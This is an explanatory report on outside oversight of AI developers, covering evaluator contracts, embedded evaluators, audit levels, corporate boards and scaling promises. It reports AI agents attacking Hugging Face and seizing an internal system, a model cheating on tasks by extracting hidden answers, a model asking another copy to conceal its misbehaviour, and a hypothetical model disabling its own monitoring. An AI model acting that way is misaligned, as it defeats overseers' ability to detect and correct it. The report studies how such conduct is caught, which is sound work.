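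Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's account did not include the instructions that the agents received. METR's report summarises them. The agents were supposed to use one particular software flaw and no other method, so OpenAI could not blame the attack on a vague request. Neither report prints the instructions in full.

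### A short leash or a useful precedent?

The *New York Times* wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the investigation. This is broadly true of the dates, redactions and data access, but METR and Redwood negotiated the questions and persuaded OpenAI to provide much more evidence than it first offered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to the short visits and the heavy use of AI to analyse the transcripts, and concluded that the result was "not exactly a complete study".

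OpenAI called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and promised to improve its support for future investigations. The investigators called it an "excellent precedent", with some justification. OpenAI showed them raw reasoning that companies usually keep secret, made nine of its researchers available and twice extended the work when the evidence proved incomplete. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account and the one Hugging Face published from its own records.

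But this precedent could also set a low standard. Another developer could choose the dates, exclude its own safeguards, allow six days and claim to be following industry practice. The part most worth copying is that METR and Redwood published their terms, so critics could see what OpenAI had left out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has since made agreements with four outside assessors, and that one agreement bars it from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

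Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks intellectual property is a poor excuse for restricting access. She pointed out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make them also care about their secrets.

### How air crash investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air crashes. It is an independent federal agency with five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It normally leaves military crashes, such as the B-29 crash, to the armed forces. Federal law gives it powers that METR and Redwood did not have.

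| | NTSB after an air crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the investigation | The operator must report an accident immediately, and the law requires an investigation | OpenAI agreed to let them in |
| Choosing the questions | The Board decides what to examine and must determine the probable cause | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions that left out the role of training |
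| Getting evidence | Staff can enter the site, take custody of the wreckage, inspect records and decide how to test parts | They could ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide |
| Questioning people | The Board can issue subpoenas, which courts enforce | They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not compel anyone to talk |
| The company's role | Its engineers can help with the facts, but the Board writes the analysis and votes on the cause | OpenAI supplied the data, commented on drafts and could cut text |
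| Publishing secrets | The Board can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, usually after hearing the owner's objections | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Paying for the work | Congress funds the Board | METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits |
| Following up | The Transportation Department must answer the Board's recommendations to it within 90 days | Nobody had to respond, and OpenAI's repairs were out of scope |

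The NTSB's power over evidence would have made a large difference in the OpenAI case. The closest equivalent to wreckage was the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and locked away. Investigators with the NTSB's powers could have taken control of a copy, run it in a secure place and tested whether it would attack again. They could also have asked the staff on call why they let the test continue after the alert in June.

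The law forbids the NTSB to release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, much as OpenAI would not let METR publish all the agents' raw reasoning. But the Board must publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant, and the airline has no veto, whereas OpenAI decided how many quotations the public could read. Aircraft makers also know the Board's rules on trade secrets before they design a plane. That would make it harder for them to demand compensation if the Board published their secrets, by the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Monsanto case.

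The NTSB also relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, because it has only a few hundred staff. These engineers know the aircraft best, but their employers may be at fault. They work under the Board's direction and may not release information without its permission. The Board excludes lawyers and insurers from the investigation. An equivalent body for AI would probably need developers' engineers too, because few outsiders could interpret a new model's logs without help.

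Companies also get some legal protection in return. People who sue for damages after a crash cannot use the Board's report as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material its staff collected. METR's report has no such protection, so OpenAI had reason to fear that anything it disclosed would help someone sue it. That may partly explain why it wanted such tight control.

The NTSB is slower than METR and Redwood, which published 91 pages about six weeks after the attack ended. It usually takes a year or more to finish a major report, although it often publishes preliminary facts within about a month. The NTSB also cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, and it is less independent from the President than it was. President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But an airline that dislikes an NTSB report cannot stop the agency from investigating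 its next crash.

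## Contracts with outside evaluators

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Most outside evaluators accept limits like these in return for access.

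### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI let METR question the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, and read the raw reasoning behind their answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risk claims and described incidents inside the company.

METR estimates a model's abilities by the length of the software tasks it can finish half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a task length of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but trusted neither number. It also reported, based on incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

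OpenAI approved all of this for publication. METR explained in a footnote that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the draft for confidential information but leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone after the review, but that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI kept to the understanding in June, but METR could not have enforced it if OpenAI had changed its mind over a more damaging result.

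OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers need written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes every output of an unreleased model and any work the tester produces using such a model. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester might not be free to explain its silence. Under another, most duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets last as long as the information remains a trade secret.

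OpenAI wrote that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy gives it more room to object, because a company and its evaluator can disagree in good faith about what a test showed.

Contracts like this can still produce useful scrutiny. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous malicious users could make its freely downloadable model gpt-oss, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI voluntarily published which of its reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

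### One unwelcome finding under three contracts

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it switches off its own monitoring when it predicts it will fail a task. The company's training records suggest that the cause is a new training method, which the company regards as a trade secret and which rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

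If the contract requires company approval, the evaluator must submit a draft before publishing. The company can approve it, ask for changes or take a month to reply. Under terms like those OpenAI published, a finding from an unreleased model is confidential from the start. After the release, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version and publish the result. But it still cannot cite the training records, and the public version may have filters that hide the behaviour it found.

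If the company can only redact, the evaluator publishes the finding and says that training probably caused it, while the company removes the description of the method. If the evaluator may not mention the cuts, readers could mistake missing evidence for a weak finding. METR and Redwood Research accepted that risk in a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency in future.

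If the evaluator has full publication rights, it also describes the training method. Other developers learn to avoid the method and regulators can ask who else uses it, but competitors also learn how the company trains its models. A company that expected this would probably not have opened its training records, and the evaluator would have known only that the model misbehaved.

Evaluators have complete freedom mainly when they need nothing from the company. METR's public list includes 15 model evaluations, three of which it carried out without the developer's involvement. All three were on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The developers could not stop METR from publishing those results, but DeepSeek did not have to answer its questions.

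For this finding, giving the company a right to redact would serve the public best, as long as the evaluator could describe what was missing and publish before the release. The company could keep its method secret, and customers would still learn of the danger.

### The September pledges and the October talks

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded outside evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence".

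Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the reasons for having evaluators on the premises. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn by questioning a finished model.

By early October the companies were asking for much more control than these promises implied, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

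Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which confirms part of the story. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

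The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, since people who review several developers can pass on know-how without meaning to. Editorial control does little to prevent this, because a person can remember a training method without writing it in a report. Two other measures under discussion address the problem more directly. Company staff would watch the evaluators at work, though employees may say less with a colleague listening. Evaluators embedded at one company also could not work at another at the same time.

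Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

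The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in late September, commits them to independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 18 September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but that it was still working out many details, including how they would report. As a new evaluator, Faculty presumably falls under the rule allowing Anthropic to approve reports.

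Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reason to want customers to trust the models.

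METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, got better terms on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a substitute for publishing information that is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

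Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. News reports differ on what METR can see. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR altogether. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen a document can at least judge whether the company was right to withhold it.

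METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic is building. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the bottom tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A company may want to see how a new partner handles secrets, but this arrangement also lets the company see how an evaluator deals with its first unwelcome finding before deciding whether to move it up a tier.

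METR has since published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based on work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This was a wider power than it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. A German translation of the assessment appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

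METR listed the main types of evidence in a table and marked which ones it could discuss. It admitted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thought ideal. Readers learned the conclusion and why they could not check it, which is more than the June approval contract guaranteed.

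### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave and why. The companies' announcements, as quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, contain these terms:

| | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
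| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, relevant training data, flagged behaviour, and records of how staff intervened in training | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but cannot object merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
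| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These agreements let outsiders examine training, which OpenAI did not allow in the summer, when it excluded the role of training from the Hugging Face investigation. METR can now choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

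OpenAI keeps more control over who takes part in an evaluation. In many cases it approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which OpenAI employees they can speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview and must approve any researchers Transluce consults. It can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

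Sydney Von Arx, the nonprofit founder who helped to trace stray OpenAI agents across the web in August, thought that only two of the four groups could really talk to employees, and pointed out that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So if managers ignored a problem, such an employee could not report it to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

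Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it hard to publish facts that exist only in people's memories, such as a manager's reason for overriding a warning.

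OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with an outside safety project. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. All three researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise".

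OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those are fair points about a pilot. The blogger thezvi welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but noted that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such checks were much of the reason for putting evaluators inside companies, and more interviews would not fill that gap.

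### Levels of assurance and access

These contracts use different words for how much an evaluator can see, so outsiders have trouble comparing them. Researchers have proposed two scales that would help.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence their results deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

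They placed best practice as of January 2026 at level 1 and recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier developers. The leading companies should reach level 2 soon, while levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic may come close to level 2. OpenAI's November agreements are harder to place because each covers only part of the company's work.

Under the same proposal, auditors would publish a summary or a redacted version of their report and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone with authority over the managers would see what the public could not. Brundage and colleagues would also stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A government-approved nonprofit would set standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation.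 Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits but would also have to meet the standards.

The other scale measures access alone. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, "black-box" access, evaluators can question a model and read its answers but know little else about it. At the middle level, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and get substantial information about how the company built and tested the model. At the top level, they can examine all of its internal workings and retrain it.

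They also propose grading the time evaluators get, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators cannot design new tests or repeat ones that go wrong, and may miss a dangerous ability. By this definition, METR had black-box access when it questioned GPT-5.6 Sol in June, even though OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning.

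Giving evaluators more access increases the risk to the company. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and someone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with measures common elsewhere, such as temporary accounts, escorts and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

Evaluators may not always need the deepest access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of a model's internal workings it could see, and looked for combinations that worked equally well.

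In tests of whether a simple model treated two groups differently, asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model. Detecting lies by four language models required some access to their internal workings, but deeper access added little. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another one.

In some kinds of audit, a company that wants to protect its design could therefore let evaluators ask more questions and use more computing power instead. This substitution works worst when the evaluator needs to check whether the company is being honest. These results are early, because the fairness and swapping experiments used very small models and a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources.

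### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. If they send these to a model on the company's computers, the company can read them and could train its next model on the answers. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but companies almost never hand over their weights.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, worked with Google to test a possible solution to this problem, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The computer's chips also produce a signed record of which software is running.

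Google and AVERI first had to approve the code. The parts containing trade secrets were hidden, so they could use only operations from a permitted list, none of which could send data out. Google then put in the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, and AVERI put in encrypted questions from an unused set. Neither saw what the other had put in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

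The pilot fell short of its design in a few ways. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because rebuilding the model entirely from public software would have taken too much work. Google's own services signed and checked the record of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many. The encryption was expected to slow the computer by less than 5%, and the main expense was lawyers' time and code reviews.

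This method would suit a bioweapons test that a developer or evaluator is afraid to publish, because only the people who wrote the questions would see them. But it does not settle who may publish the results. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and the public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini scored. An enclave also cannot help an evaluator find out what managers knew or why they released a model.

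Apollo has proposed examining that kind of conduct. In July 2026 it argued that a model might show signs of deceiving its developers partway through training and hide them by the end, so outsiders should test intermediate versions, read the training data and review how staff responded to each warning sign. A developer that keeps retraining a model until its reasoning looks better might only be teaching it to hide its intentions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers some of this, including records of the changes staff made during training.

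### Invited evaluators and state inspectors

Anthropic compared METR's position with that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank inspectors have access by statute, and a bank that shut them out would face penalties and could lose its licence. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR on site, and the company could let the arrangement lapse after a report it disliked.

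Inspectors of state secrets also get their access from the state, as the board that reviewed the NSA's phone records programme did. But a security clearance would not give an inspector access to an AI company's files. The inspector would also need a law that applied to the company, as auditors in Illinois will have from 2028.

A state inspector can also lose access, as the board's three dismissed members did. An AI company could not dismiss a government inspector itself, but it could lobby the officials who can. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas bank inspectors keep most of their findings about particular banks confidential. But METR cannot order a company to change, as a bank regulator can, and can only hope that publicity has an effect.

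Evaluators have some leverage because they can refuse to lend their name. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 the organisation declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal can embarrass a company that wants to advertise outside testing. But the evaluator also loses something, according to Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI. She told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

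Losing one host matters less to an evaluator that has several. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither could end all of its embedded work by withdrawing. The companies have proposed a ban on working at two developers at once. If they applied it to whole organisations, METR would have to choose one company and would then depend on it.

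## Company boards and company promises

METR can warn a developer or the public that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing it. The company's managers make that decision, and its board can overrule them. Directors have a right to see a company's secrets, so managers cannot easily use confidentiality to withhold information from them. At most companies, however, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to pursue profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power over their boards to people whose job is to protect the public.

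### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan for about a year. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

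In October 2025 they let OpenAI adopt a different plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion (KPBS, 2025).

The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its members choose their own successors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions that OpenAI accepted. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

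The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive about safety. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, and the Foundation's board settles any dispute about what is reasonable. On paper, the committee could therefore learn far more than OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research see in the summer of 2026.

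California's Attorney General can ask to meet some of the Foundation's directors twice a year and the company's senior managers every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control. The Attorney General can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute over the conditions. But the public does not hear what happens at the meetings, and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its power over releases.

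A board's formal powers can prove weak in practice, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public almost no evidence. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Directors who cannot explain a decision in public may struggle to defend it against staff and investors.

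### The safety committee and the July 2026 attack

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the conditions "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, though the coalition still thought the restructuring contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission.

Within a year, the coalition doubted that the Foundation was using its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed to the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when staff let a hacking test continue after an alert and restarted testing after agents had taken over an internal system. The 2025 conditions cover such decisions, but the public does not know whether the safety committee heard about them at the time. METR and Redwood could not answer that question because their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

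The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had staff to help it oversee the company. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If other directors see the Foundation that way, they may not expect it to question the company's safety work.

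Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, citing the July attack and other incidents. The attack does not show that anyone put profit first, since engineers can misjudge an alert for many reasons. Minutes and internal messages might show whether anyone did, but OpenAI has not published them.

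Kolter's testimony at the same trial helps OpenAI's case. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI also said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The committee seems to use its power over releases. But most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, so a committee that mainly reviews models shortly before release could easily have missed the danger.

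Critics also complained that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter sat on the company's board too. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that OpenAI presents on its website as customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment appears to meet a condition that a second director serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

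Christiano, an expert on dangerous AI who is joining OpenAI's committee, also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the center, so the government will lose his help with testing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law allows its directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough. They created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares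 to the public.

That majority is narrow. The trust chooses three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. But it can appoint or remove the fourth only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats.

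Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's formal control has thus made it easier for a founder to influence who gets the deciding seat.

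Anthropic must regularly brief its trustees on training, safety tests and safeguards, and send them its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. In April 2026 the trustees gained the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. They usually have no direct vote on releasing a model either. The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks, in which case both the trust and the board must approve the risk report. Anthropic's board need only consult the trustees before changing this rule. Without a vote, the trust would have to replace directors and wait for them to overrule or replace the managers, which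 might not happen before a planned release.

Outsiders have long questioned whether shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The terms were hard to check because, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

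Some way to overrule the trustees is sensible, since nobody elected them and they could make bad decisions too. But if the founders can do it with their employees' support, the trust is weakest when founders and employees agree with each other but not with the trustees.

### How an elected committee differs

The Senate intelligence committee does a similar job for the government.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Senate intelligence committee |
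|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The Foundation's board, which also chooses its own successors | The existing trustees | Party leaders, from among senators whom voters elected |
| What it can see | What the company's directors see about safety, and whatever research and staff the Foundation reasonably needs | Risk reports and regular briefings | Classified briefings and records, and evidence it obtains by subpoena |
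| What it can stop | The release of a model | Nothing directly in most cases; it can replace directors | Nothing directly; Congress can cut funding or let a legal power expire |
| Whom it reports to | The Foundation's board, whose members meet California's Attorney General | No outside body | The Senate and the voters, but it cannot tell voters secrets |
| Who can overrule or weaken it | The Foundation's board, after telling the attorneys general | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | The Senate, and voters at the next election |

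OpenAI's committee has the most direct power of the three. Kolter and his colleagues can stop a model in a day, while the senators who objected to the NSA's phone records programme could not stop it in years. The committee's members probably also understand the technology better than most politicians would.

But voters cannot remove Kolter or the trustees for being too lenient. A company committee also has little reason to publish its disagreements with managers, whereas senators from the minority party often have a political reason to publicise theirs. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom voters choose, are the closest OpenAI has to elected overseers. Anthropic's trust has no such link to an elected official.

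### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also made public promises about when it would stop work. It published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. In the 2025 version, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

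Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with narrower promises. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at first as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. It now promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
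- **All its competitors are careful.** If every company with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic has not promised to wait if a careless rival is close behind. These promises also do not require a delay for a model that could greatly help people make biological weapons but could not speed up AI research that much. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones.

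Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on all developers, so if one stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the policy's rewrite said that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The company had always reserved the right to drop its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and could not back out.

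The main objection is that the new policy removes the promise to pause when rivals are close, which is when the promise matters most because a company is most tempted to continue. Developers can each cite the others as a reason to continue. Anthropic answers that it remains free to pause at any time. In a July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing even when the policy did not require it.

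When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The July policy contained no such unconditional promise. A few weeks before Amodei's statement, Mowshowitz had read the share filing and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

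### Who can tell how big the lead is?

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and believes it is six months ahead of everyone else. Under its policy, it holds the model back while it works on the safety argument. In April its managers hear that a rival has trained a similar model. They decide the company no longer has a significant lead and release the model in May.

An outsider would need three kinds of evidence to judge whether Anthropic had kept its promise. The first is internal tests, which would show whether the model was highly capable in March. METR has assessed a closely related question, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. The second is information about what the rival had trained, which is the rival's trade secret. The third is private messages or testimony, since only these would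 show what Anthropic's managers believed.

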